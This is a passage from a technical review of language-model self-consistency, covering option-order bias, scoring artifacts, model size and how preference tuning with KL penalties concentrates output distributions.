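Zheng and colleagues ran two experiments to separate the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its position. In one, they shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom and a letter no longer indicated a position. In the other, they removed the letters and had the model choose among the options themselves. They calculated accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D, then took the standard deviation of the four figures. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation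 was 5.5 points with normal lettering, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters.

The imbalance remained when the letters no longer matched their usual positions, but removing the letters almost eliminated it, so letter bias was the main cause in this model. The same was true of most of the other models. Llama 30B, however, kept a pronounced position bias without the letters, and in two Llama 2 models removing the letters slightly increased the imbalance on some benchmarks. Telling GPT-3.5-turbo that the options were in random order didn't reduce the imbalance.

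Another design, used in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), isolates the effect of position by presenting the same question with its options in up to eight orders while each option keeps its label.

Testing every order of four options takes 24 prompts, but four prompts are enough to put each option in each position once if the list is rotated. This cancels, on average, a fixed preference for a letter or position.

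Researchers don't agree on whether models usually favor earlier or later options. *GYROval* cites one study that found a preference for option A in 43 models and another that found a preference for later options. People also show both patterns in surveys, where they tend to favor early options when they read a list and late ones when they hear it.

### Option order in newer models

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the moving-answer test on eight newer models at temperature zero. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions for the correct answer for four of these models.

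| Model | English, direct answer | English, step by step | Chinese, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the largest models are much more robust than small ones. Most of their English results support this, but GPT-5.2 had a gap of nearly 21 points in Chinese. Examples in the prompt can also create a bias. Adding five solved questions increased Qwen3 1.7B's gap from 15 to 57 points when it answered directly.

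A small accuracy gap doesn't guarantee that a model keeps choosing the same option, and neither does an even use of the letters. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes an exact relationship between letter use and changed answers. Suppose every option appears equally often in each of k positions. If a model always picks the same option on a question, its choices are spread evenly over the letters, because the option itself is. Only the questions on which its choice changes can make its use of letters uneven. If F is the share of those questions (the flip rate) and gᵢ is how often the model picks letter i on them, then its overall rate for that letter is

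(1 − F) ÷ k + F × gᵢ

The standard deviation of the overall rates is therefore F times the standard deviation of the gᵢ, which the paper calls positional skew. Suppose a model changes its choice on 20% of four-option questions and picks A, B, C and D on those questions 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. Its overall rates would be 28%, 26%, 24% and 22%, which looks like a mild bias. A model that changed its choice on 40% of questions but picked each letter equally often would appear to have no bias.

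*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) separately measured how often models changed their choices when options were reordered (flip rate) and how strongly those changes favored particular letters (skew). More accurate models had lower flip rates, with a rank correlation of −0.95. The correlation between accuracy and skew was only −0.33, so when more accurate models did change their choices, their lean toward particular letters wasn't reliably smaller. High accuracy can also hide position bias from statistical tests. *Bits or permutations?* cites work by Tamba that ran every answer order on four commercial models and could detect position bias only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%.

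In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Claude gave 29,580 answers to questions about military escalation, with five options in random order. It chose the first option 22.1% of the time, when an even spread would give 20%. With so many answers the difference is statistically clear, but the overall rate doesn't show whether Claude had a strong preference for the first position on a few questions or a weak one on many.

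Some current models show little preference for any answer position, even when they see almost nothing but the options. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave models the answer options from a legal test without the questions. GPT-5.6 chose each of the four positions almost equally often, while a Claude Sonnet model did not. GPT-5.6 also got about half the answers right regardless of where the correct option appeared.

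Direct counts of changed answers are more informative about self-agreement. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared results on law-school admission questions before and after shuffling the options. The frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, switched between right and wrong answers on 0.5–6.2% of questions, and small models did so on 25–30%. About as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right, which the paper takes as a sign of randomness rather than position bias.

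That inference is uncertain because a model with a strong preference for A would show the same balance, since shuffling moves about as many correct answers into position A as out of it. The paper's better evidence is that the models' letter choices didn't differ significantly from an even spread. But neither result separates the effect of order from ordinary variation between runs. That would require repeating the questions in their original order and counting how many answers changed.

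The effect of reordering options also depends on the kind of choice. *More Choices, Fewer Decisions* (2026) tested models that pick a label directly from a menu. Choices under two random orders agreed on at least 95.6% of items when the labels were separate categories, but on only 58–78% when the labels formed a scale, such as very negative to very positive. Neighboring points on a scale are often both defensible, so a small effect of order may be enough to change the choice. Randomizing the order changed average accuracy by at most 0.95 points for any model on either kind of task.

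### Does the scoring method create the disagreement?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the way researchers grade answers. Many benchmarks use exact matching, which can mark a correct reply wrong because its format is unexpected. Others use likelihood scoring, which ignores the written reply and counts the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. Either method can record a changed answer when a new prompt template changes only how the model would express it.

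To test this, Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and greedy decoding. They graded most of the results twice, once with the conventional method and once by having Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 9B under conventional likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

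A model judge isn't always necessary. On the MATH benchmark, a program that recognized equivalent mathematical expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

This is good evidence that scoring can create very large swings in accuracy, and it casts doubt on early results such as the 76-point swing from formatting. But Hua and colleagues used newer models and their own templates, so their experiment can't show how much of that swing came from scoring.

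The paper's main measures, the stability of averages and rankings, can hide changes in whether individual answers are correct. Human annotators graded the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of the questions. The paper presents this as a sign of stability, but correctness varied between templates for the other 27%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, it varied for 48%. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's average accuracy varied by only half a point, but its correctness changed on 7 of the 50 questions.

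The objection also partly applies to option order. For the open models, Zheng and colleagues looked only at the probabilities of the option letters as the first token of a reply. *Look at the Text* (2024) compared those probabilities with the answers that models wrote. According to *Bits or permutations?*, the written answers were more robust to reordering when the two disagreed. Studies that use only first-token probabilities can therefore overstate how much reordering would affect a user who reads the whole reply.

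Faghih and colleagues had already dealt with most of this problem, because they graded factual replies by meaning and mathematical replies after normalization. They still found mismatch rates of 7–22% on SimpleQA for the four GPT models. Their results are compatible with those of Hua and colleagues, who changed the instructions and answer format around the question, whereas Faghih and colleagues changed the question itself.

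Grading by meaning introduces errors, since a judge that grades equivalent borderline replies differently will record disagreement where there was none. Kelly and colleagues had a second model review the replies their judge had marked wrong. It flagged only 3% of them as possibly correct, or about 0.3% of all replies.

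## Do larger models agree with themselves more?

Larger models usually agree with themselves more, but much of the gain comes from getting more questions right. Size means the number of parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training. Models from different companies also differ in their data and training methods, so the clearest evidence comes from comparing different sizes of model within one family.

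### Six sizes of Qwen3

Faghih and colleagues gave their reworded questions to six Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. The larger models had lower mismatch rates on average, but this trend was less uniform across individual benchmarks. The table shows the share of paraphrase sets with at least two conflicting answers when the models' reasoning mode was off.

| Parameters | GSM8K | MATH-500 | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA |
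|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.6% | 27.1% | 41.1% | 8.2% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 21.5% | 39.2% | 47.2% |
| 4 billion | 23.1% | 14.6% | 47.4% | 43.1% |
| 8 billion | 20.8% | 9.1% | 31.4% | 35.6% |
| 14 billion | 17.2% | 6.3% | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| 32 billion | 16.5% | 12.3% | 25.8% | 35.5% |

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the rate fell with each increase in model size. It halved between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, but a further eightfold increase reduced it by less than a third. The more detailed rates in the appendix put the smallest model closer to 65% and the largest at about 29%.

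On MATH-500, the rate doubled between the last two sizes. Each figure is based on only about 140 questions, so the increase is about nine questions.

SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, seems to show the opposite trend because the smallest model rarely tried to answer. That model was by far the most consistent, but it declined 96% of the reworded questions and got almost none right. The 1.7-billion-parameter model declined 69% and the 32-billion-parameter model 35%.

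Even the 32-billion-parameter model was right only about 4% of the time, so most of its conflicts were between a wrong answer and no answer. Someone asking it about an obscure fact could get a false answer to one wording and "I don't know" to another. The SimpleQA figures also understate disagreement, because two different wrong answers get the same label and so count as agreement.

### Agreement that comes from accuracy

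Suppose a model has a chance a of being right each time it answers a question. Two independent answers match in correctness if both are right or both are wrong, so the chance of a match is

a² + (1 − a)²

This agreement rate is lowest, at 50%, when accuracy (a) is 50%. It is 52% when a is 60%, and about 90% when a is 95%. If a larger model raises accuracy from 60% to 95%, its answers will look much more consistent, even if it handles rewording no better.

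On very hard questions, agreement falls as models improve. When a model's accuracy rises from 5% to 50%, its agreement drops from about 90% to 50%. Faghih and colleagues compared the share of questions models answered correctly in the original wording with the share they answered correctly in every wording. The gap tended to be widest for models of intermediate ability, which fits this formula.

A fair test of whether size affects consistency would hold accuracy fixed. For example, an experimenter could choose questions for each model so that both were right 70% of the time, then compare how often their answers changed. The models would also need to have the same training recipe, prompts, decoding and grading, and to decline a similar share of questions.

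The published Qwen3 figures allow a rougher correction. It compares two rates: how often two wordings of the same question got different labels, and how often two replies drawn at random from the whole benchmark would. The smallest model was right on 58.3% of the GSM8K wordings, so two random replies would differ in correctness

2 × 0.583 × 0.417 ≈ 48.6%

of the time. The observed rate was 23%, or 0.47 times as high. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same kind of ratio, subtracted from one. For SimpleQA, the calculation uses the shares of all three labels.

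| Parameters | GSM8K observed | GSM8K expected | Ratio | SimpleQA observed | SimpleQA expected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 23% | 48.6% | 0.47 | 5% | 7.3% | 0.68 |
| 1.7 billion | 16% | 35.0% | 0.46 | 22% | 43.4% | 0.51 |
| 4 billion | 12% | 24.7% | 0.49 | 20% | 50.7% | 0.39 |
| 8 billion | 11% | 22.6% | 0.49 | 17% | 51.9% | 0.33 |
| 14 billion | 9% | 19.6% | 0.46 | 18% | 50.0% | 0.36 |
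| 32 billion | 9% | 19.7% | 0.46 | 17% | 50.2% | 0.34 |

The correction changes both results. On GSM8K, observed disagreement fell by more than half but the ratio hardly changed, so higher accuracy could account for nearly all of the improvement. On SimpleQA, the smallest model is the least consistent of the six after the correction. It rarely attempted an answer, and its attempts were scattered across wordings more than they were concentrated on particular questions. The ratio halved by 8 billion parameters and then leveled off. On TruthfulQA, it fell from 0.36 to 0.24, so the larger models were also more consistent there than the mix of labels would predict.

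These ratios are approximate because the observed rates are rounded to whole percentages and count each wording as agreeing with itself, which lowers every ratio a little. The correction may also understate the larger models' consistency on GSM8K, because faulty paraphrases cause a larger share of their disagreement. When GPT-5 also had to approve the paraphrases, the mismatch rate fell from 4.1% to 2.9% for the 32-billion-parameter model but rose from 17.7% to 18.8% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model.

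Right-or-wrong labels also don't show whether a model repeats the same wrong answer. The chance that two wordings of a GSM8K question led to different numbers fell from 42% for the smallest model to 11% for the largest. These rates imply that when both answers were wrong, they differed about 63% of the time for the smallest model and very roughly 30% for the largest. The largest model made fewer mistakes but was more likely to repeat the same one when a question was reworded, a pattern also seen in reasoning models.

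The uncorrected rate is still the relevant one for users, because an answer is no less stable when the question has become easy for the model. The corrected ratio is more useful for judging whether a larger model will be more consistent on questions that are still hard for it.

### Comparisons across model families

A model's accuracy and consistency can also be related in ways that have little to do with understanding the question. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* tested 34 models on paraphrases from six multiple-choice benchmarks. Among models with 16 to 150 billion parameters, the more accurate ones tended to be more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.51.

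Neither figure is a correlation between size and consistency. The positive one is also expected from the accuracy formula, because the larger models averaged 72–87% accuracy, well above one half.

Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models repeat the same answer because they barely understand the question. Six of the smaller models in their study have almost identical accuracy on each benchmark, always between 22% and 27%. This would happen if they all chose the same option number every time, which would also make each model perfectly consistent. The prompt may have encouraged this by asking for a number from 1 to 4 and giving "1" as an example of a valid reply.

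Campese and Lauriola, in *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering*, compared consistency with model size. They took 1,000 factual questions, had other models reword them in six languages, and tested 11 open models of 3.8 to 235 billion parameters. A separate model converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the consistency score was the average similarity between these lists.

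The score's correlation with model size was 0.42 across all languages and 0.49 in English. With only 11 models, a correlation of 0.42 isn't clearly different from zero. Measuring size by the logarithm of the parameter count, so that each doubling counts equally, raises the 0.42 to about 0.54.

Comparisons within families are more informative. The larger versions of Phi-4, Apertus and GPT-OSS scored 5.6 to 8.6 points higher than the smaller ones on a 100-point scale. Qwen3's score rose from 43.1 at 4 billion parameters to 49.1 at 80 billion, then fell to 46.1 at 235 billion, even though accuracy rose from 35% to 41% over that last step. Campese and Lauriola conclude that size predicts consistency better than accuracy does, but in their English results, accuracy correlates more strongly with consistency (0.64) than size does. Differences in length and style between answers that state the same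 fact can also affect their measure.

De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) found in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* that larger models were less consistent than smaller ones. They tested seven models on problems altered in ways meant to preserve the meaning, such as paraphrasing, reordering the facts, or adding a business or academic context. Qwen3-30B-A3B was the most consistent, with 79.6% of its responses unchanged in substance.

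Model size can be ambiguous, as the winner's name shows. It has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. The seven models also came from four families, so the result shows that size is a poor guide when choosing between families, but not that enlarging a particular model makes it less consistent.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) makes a well-known case against trusting larger models, but it gives little support to the idea that they contradict themselves more. The study found that scaling and tuning made answers more stable when questions were reworded, although pockets of variability remained. "Less reliable" in the title refers largely to where errors occur, which is a matter of accuracy rather than self-agreement. The models did better on questions that people found easy, but even the larger,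 more heavily tuned models had no range of easy questions on which they never made mistakes.

### Questions with no single right answer

Ambiguous questions and matters of preference avoid the accuracy problem, because a model can't become more consistent on them just by learning the right answer. In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (2023), Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues asked OpenAI models to continue number sequences that fit more than one rule. For example, the sequence 1, 2, 4 can continue with 8 (doubling) or 7 (adding 1, then 2, then 3).

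The models were consistent 67–82% of the time on average, and the more capable ones were more consistent. However, a test of their token probabilities showed that they usually still assigned significant probability to alternative answers. A model can therefore give consistent answers under greedy decoding even though its output distribution is fairly wide.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports a similar trend in choices between outcomes. More capable models made more coherent choices, meaning that a utility function fit those choices better. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, and the model prefers the outcome with the higher number. No such function fits the choices of a model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

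A model that made the same circular choices every time would agree with itself without being coherent in this sense. Both studies also compared models by capability, which grows with better data and training as well as with size.

The pattern is less regular across three sizes of Meta's Llama. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) described a traveler to each model and asked it to list likely destinations, with probabilities, from 300 US airports. They repeated the prompt 20 times at a temperature of 0.2. The table shows the results for a traveler leaving Indianapolis.

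| Llama model | Destinations in first reply | Different destinations in 20 replies | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 29 | 100 | 245% |
| 70 billion | 19 | 32 | 68% |
| 405 billion | 30 | 54 | 80% |

The total falls and then rises with model size. But the 405-billion model also listed more destinations in a single reply, so its higher total is only weak evidence of instability. Relative to the number of destinations in the first reply, the two larger models added new ones at similar rates, while the smallest added far more.

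The 70-billion-parameter model is also from a later release, Llama 3.3, while the other two are Llama 3.1 models. Differences in training could explain why its result doesn't fall between theirs. Each reply was a written list of probabilities, so the experiment measured how repeatable those lists are. That may differ from how often a model would pick the same airport if asked to name one.

Agreement within a model didn't lead to agreement between models, so the larger models weren't just making the smaller models' choices more consistently. Across 20 traveler profiles, the 70- and 405-billion-parameter models put the same destination first only 30% of the time, and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models only 5%.

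### Which questions benefit from size?

The effect of size can differ sharply between benchmarks, even for the same pair of models. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) compared small and large versions of two model families on five benchmarks for safety and bias. On four of them, each model was tested in four settings, which combined two prompt templates with two ways of reading answers, either from the model's written reply or from the probabilities of the options. The fifth, CrowS-Pairs, allowed only the probability method. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each model's highest and lowest scores.

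| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B | Yi-1.5 9B | Yi-1.5 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (refusing harmless requests) | 34.6 | 6.8 | 13.9 | 2.0 |
| ToxiGen (implicit hate speech) | 21.7 | 3.7 | 10.2 | 4.2 |
| CrowS-Pairs (social bias) | 1.4 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 44.5 | 46.2 | 41.1 | 44.2 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 49.4 | 63.1 | 21.7 | 27.5 |

The split appears in both model families, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one, although Li, Fan and Zhuang caution that two sizes per family can't establish a general trend. Accuracy probably explains part of the split, because scores near the maximum have less room to vary. Judging from the published figures, the larger models averaged 83–87% on XSTest and ToxiGen, where the range narrowed sharply, but only 55–66% on BBQ and TruthfulQA, where it didn't. But the smaller models already averaged 73–79% on XSTest and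 ToxiGen, so a ceiling can't account for all of the narrowing.

The wide ranges on the other two benchmarks partly reflect the scoring methods. The ranges also show variation in average scores rather than in individual answers. This may be why TruthfulQA scores became more variable with model size here, while Qwen3's answers to reworded TruthfulQA questions became more consistent.

Size therefore improves consistency most on questions with a definite answer that the larger model gets right nearly every time, such as grade-school mathematics and common general knowledge. Most of this large gain comes from higher accuracy. The gain is smaller on obscure facts. A larger model attempts more of these questions without getting many more of them right, and over a third of the SimpleQA paraphrase sets still produced conflicting answers at 32 billion parameters.

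On ambiguous questions and preferences, the smallest models tend to be the least consistent, but models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters show no clear trend. The evidence covers only single answers from open or older commercial models, so it doesn't show whether larger models are more consistent as agents, whose work involves many steps that depend on each other.

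## Why does preference tuning draw repeated samples toward one answer?

Preference tuning can turn raters' slight preference for one answer into a large difference in probability, so repeated samples tend to give the same answer. Two models of the same size can therefore have very different output distributions, depending on how their developers tuned them.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

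Developers convert raters' choices between pairs of replies into a score, or reward, for each reply. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe in *Direct Preference Optimization*. If two replies have rewards r₁ and r₂, then

chance that raters prefer reply 1 = exp(r₁) ÷ (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

How often raters choose one reply over another depends only on the gap between the two rewards. With a gap of 0.2, they choose the reply with the higher reward about 55% of the time, and with a gap of 1, about 73% of the time. Developers fit a reward model by finding the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most likely.

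In RLHF, they then adjust the language model to earn a high reward while staying close to a reference model, which is usually a copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning. For a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y))

Here π(y) is the tuned model's probability of giving reply y, and π_ref(y) is the reference model's. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models have the same distribution and grows as the tuned model concentrates on replies that the reference model rarely gave. β determines how much reward the tuned model must gain to offset its divergence from the reference.

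Without the KL penalty, the best possible model would give only the highest-scoring reply, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. When several replies tie for the highest reward, a model that always gives the same one scores as well as a model that varies among them, as Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization*.

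### The optimum and a worked example

With the penalty, the best possible distribution multiplies each reply's reference probability by exp(reward ÷ β) and rescales the results to sum to one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is the sum of all the products. To see why this is the optimum, solve the formula for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π*(y) ÷ π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Putting this into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

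J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) ÷ π*(y))

The first term does not depend on the tuned model. The sum is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*.

Suppose a question has three possible answers and β is 0.1. To keep the example simple, treat each answer as a single reply.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward ÷ β) | Product | New probability |
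|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 22,026 | 11,013 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2,981 | 894 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2,981 | 596 | 0.05 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 0.2 means that raters prefer A to B only 55% of the time, or at odds of 1.22 to 1. At the optimum, tuning multiplies the model's odds of answering A rather than B by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. Here 1/β is 10, so the factor is 7.4. This raises the chance that two samples agree from 38% to 78% and lowers answer entropy from 1.49 to 0.64 bits.

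The objective's value is 0.900 if the model doesn't change, 0.931 if it always answers A and 0.943 at the optimum. The penalty therefore preserves some variation, but how much depends heavily on β:

| β | Probability of A | Two samples agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 78% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 96% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Lanchantin and colleagues used a β of 0.1 in their experiments. They note that raising β to preserve variety also keeps the model close to a reference model that people like less. Values of β from different projects aren't directly comparable, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

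If A, B and C all had the same reward, tuning would leave their probabilities unchanged, because it would multiply each one by the same factor and rescaling would cancel that factor.

Preference tuning can even make a model less consistent. Suppose C is the best answer, with a reward of 1.0, the other answers have a reward of 0.8, and β is 0.2. The probabilities of A, B and C become 0.37, 0.22 and 0.40. The chance that two samples agree falls from 38% to 35%, because tuning has made a rare answer more likely but not yet dominant. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) disputes the common belief that mode collapse is inevitable, and reports that some models give more varied outputs than they should.

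DPO aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the formula for r(y) above. The term β log Z is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares two of them. The comparison then depends only on the probabilities of the tuned and reference models, so developers can fit the language model directly to the raters' choices. RLHF and DPO can still produce different models, because training doesn't reach the optimum exactly.

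The same calculation applies when raters disagree. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite agreement rates of 63–77% among raters or between raters and researchers. They warn that a single reward model treats disagreement as noise, so the majority's preference prevails. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one reply and 40% prefer another, and the reference model gives both equally often. The tuned model would give the majority's choice 60% of the time with β at 1, matching the raters, but 98% of the time with β at 0.1.

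### Typicality bias

According to the formula, equally good answers should keep their original proportions, but in practice raters may not score them equally. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters tend to prefer familiar, predictable text, which they call typicality bias. They cite psychological research suggesting that people like things they have seen before and find text more truthful when it is easy to process.

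Zhang and colleagues use the reference model's log-probability as a measure of how typical a reply is. Leaving out a noise term, the reward becomes

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

where r_true is the reply's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. Dividing α log π_ref by β and taking the exponential gives π_ref to the power α/β. The optimum already contains one factor of π_ref, so the powers add up:

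π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y) ÷ β)

If A, B and C are equally good and α/β is 1, tuning squares their probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rescales them to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The chance that two samples agree rises from 38% to 50%. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to the probabilities of whole answers would have exactly the same effect, but tuning builds the change into the model itself.

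The bias can also favor a worse answer. Suppose C has a true reward of 1.0, A and B each have 0.8, and β is 0.1. Tuning on unbiased ratings would give C a probability of 0.65. With α/β at 2, C's probability falls to 0.28 and A's rises to 0.59. Repeated samples would then agree fairly often on A, which is more familiar but worse.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two replies in each pair had the same correctness rating, and the researchers checked whether raters found the more typical one more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base as the measure of typicality and 0.65 with another base model, GLM 4.5 Base. Both estimates had a margin of 0.07 and were clearly above zero.

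This is good evidence that raters favor typical text, but weaker evidence that they do so for no good reason. Two equally correct replies can differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer one may also be more predictable, so some of the measured bias could be a reasonable preference for better writing.

The estimates of α also aren't enough to predict how much a real model would sharpen. Zhang and colleagues measured typicality as an average per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply, which is 100 times the average for a 100-token reply. If β were 0.1 and rewards were on the same scale as the helpfulness ratings, putting an α of 0.57 into the formula would give an exponent of 6.7. If raters respond to the average per token, the exponent for 100-token replies would be only 1.06.

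Collecting more ratings wouldn't remove the bias if most raters share it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* argues that, for preference data in general, even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve raters' preference for conventional replies.

### Is collapse built into the objective?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) go further in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They argue that, under common settings, the optimum itself has a single peak, so a model would lose variety even with unlimited computing power and perfect training. They compare any two replies through the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum:

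π*(y₁) ÷ π*(y₂) = (π_ref(y₁) ÷ π_ref(y₂)) × exp((r₁ − r₂) ÷ β)

When rewards differ and β is small, the exponential term outweighs the reference probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues give the example of two replies with equal reference probabilities, a reward gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, which they describe as a common value. The better reply becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. With a β of 0.1, it would be only 2.7 times as likely, so the strength of the argument depends on the β that developers use.

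When two answers earn equal rewards, the exponential is 1, so their probability ratio stays the same as in the reference model. If the reference model gave one good answer a hundredth as often as another, that answer stays a hundredth as likely after tuning, whatever the value of β. This matters most for verifiable rewards, where every correct answer typically earns the same score.

Between these cases, β determines whether the optimum favors the better answer or the one the reference model gives more often. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the reference model gave an answer with a reward of 0.75 about 1.7% of the time and a better answer, with a reward of 1.0, about 0.26% of the time. The two answers are equally likely at the optimum when β is about 0.13, and the better one is more likely only when β is smaller.

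GX-Chen and colleagues argue that a penalty using either direction of the KL divergence can produce an optimum with one peak or many. Other researchers have blamed collapse on the direction of the usual penalty, reverse KL, which has a reputation for settling on one peak of a distribution, while forward KL has one for covering them all. GX-Chen and colleagues attribute these reputations to models too simple to fit the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A language model is flexible enough to match several peaks with either penalty.

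*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but only in the sense that every answer with some probability under the reference model keeps a probability above zero at the optimum. That probability can be tiny. In the worked example with β at 0.01, answers B and C together would have a probability of about two in a billion, so ordinary sampling would almost never produce them.

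GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on a prompt asking it to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was right, and anything else earned 0. They repeated the training with several values of β and several random seeds. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which was the more likely answer before training.

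This result is more extreme than their theory predicts. Because 1 and 2 earned equal rewards, the optimum should have preserved the original ratio between them. A strong initial preference for 1 could explain why most runs ended with 1, but not why some ended with 2. Something in the training process must also have pushed the model toward a single answer.

### Does training favor whatever is already common?

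Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that maximizing average reward creates a feedback loop in which the answers a model samples more often receive larger total updates and become still more common.

Their theorem describes an idealized model that chooses directly among a fixed set of answers and learns in infinitely small steps. Each answer has an advantage a, which is its reward minus the model's current average reward. For any two answers i and j with probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ,

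rate of change of log(pᵢ ÷ pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A and B are both correct and earn 1, while C is wrong and earns 0. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B each have an advantage of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The update is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for A and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for B. A's lead over B therefore grows, even though both answers are equally good. This drift slows as C becomes rare, because the average reward approaches 1 and the advantages shrink toward zero.

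Sinha and colleagues describe collapse as inevitable even when rewards are equal, but their theorem doesn't support this in every case. If every answer earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the expected update is zero. Only chance variation in the samples could move the model toward one answer. The feedback loop requires some worse answers, which give the good ones an advantage.

The theorem also applies to reward maximization without a KL penalty. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty opposes the drift, but say it needs careful tuning and doesn't remove the cause.

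GX-Chen and colleagues describe the distribution that perfect training would produce, while Sinha and colleagues describe how probabilities move during training. At the optimum with a KL penalty, equally good answers keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference model, but in the feedback loop, the more common answer keeps gaining probability.

Small experiments suggest that the feedback loop has a real effect. Sinha and colleagues trained a program to move through a grid to one of two endpoints with equal rewards, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. If the program chose evenly among all the paths, it would reach the first endpoint 83% of the time. With the standard algorithm, it reached both endpoints early in training but later reached the first nearly 100% of the time, even with a bonus for keeping its choices varied.

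Lanchantin and colleagues found a similar difference in DPO. Variety fell further when they kept drawing new training replies from the changing model than when they used a fixed set. They point out that a model with less varied replies also produces less varied training data. This feedback loop would cause the larger drop, whereas the optimum alone doesn't depend on where the training replies come from.

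GX-Chen's and Sinha's groups both got more varied answers by changing the rewards. But their changes altered the optimum as well as the updates, so the results don't show which explanation matters more. Their language-model experiments also used mainly automatic rewards and models of at most 4 billion parameters, so they can't show how much each mechanism contributes to the preference tuning of a large commercial model.

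### When collapse is desirable

Preference tuning is often meant to concentrate a model's samples on one answer. A base model imitates the mixture of claims in its training text, including the false ones. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer might want a model to know about it, but not to assert it in half of its replies.

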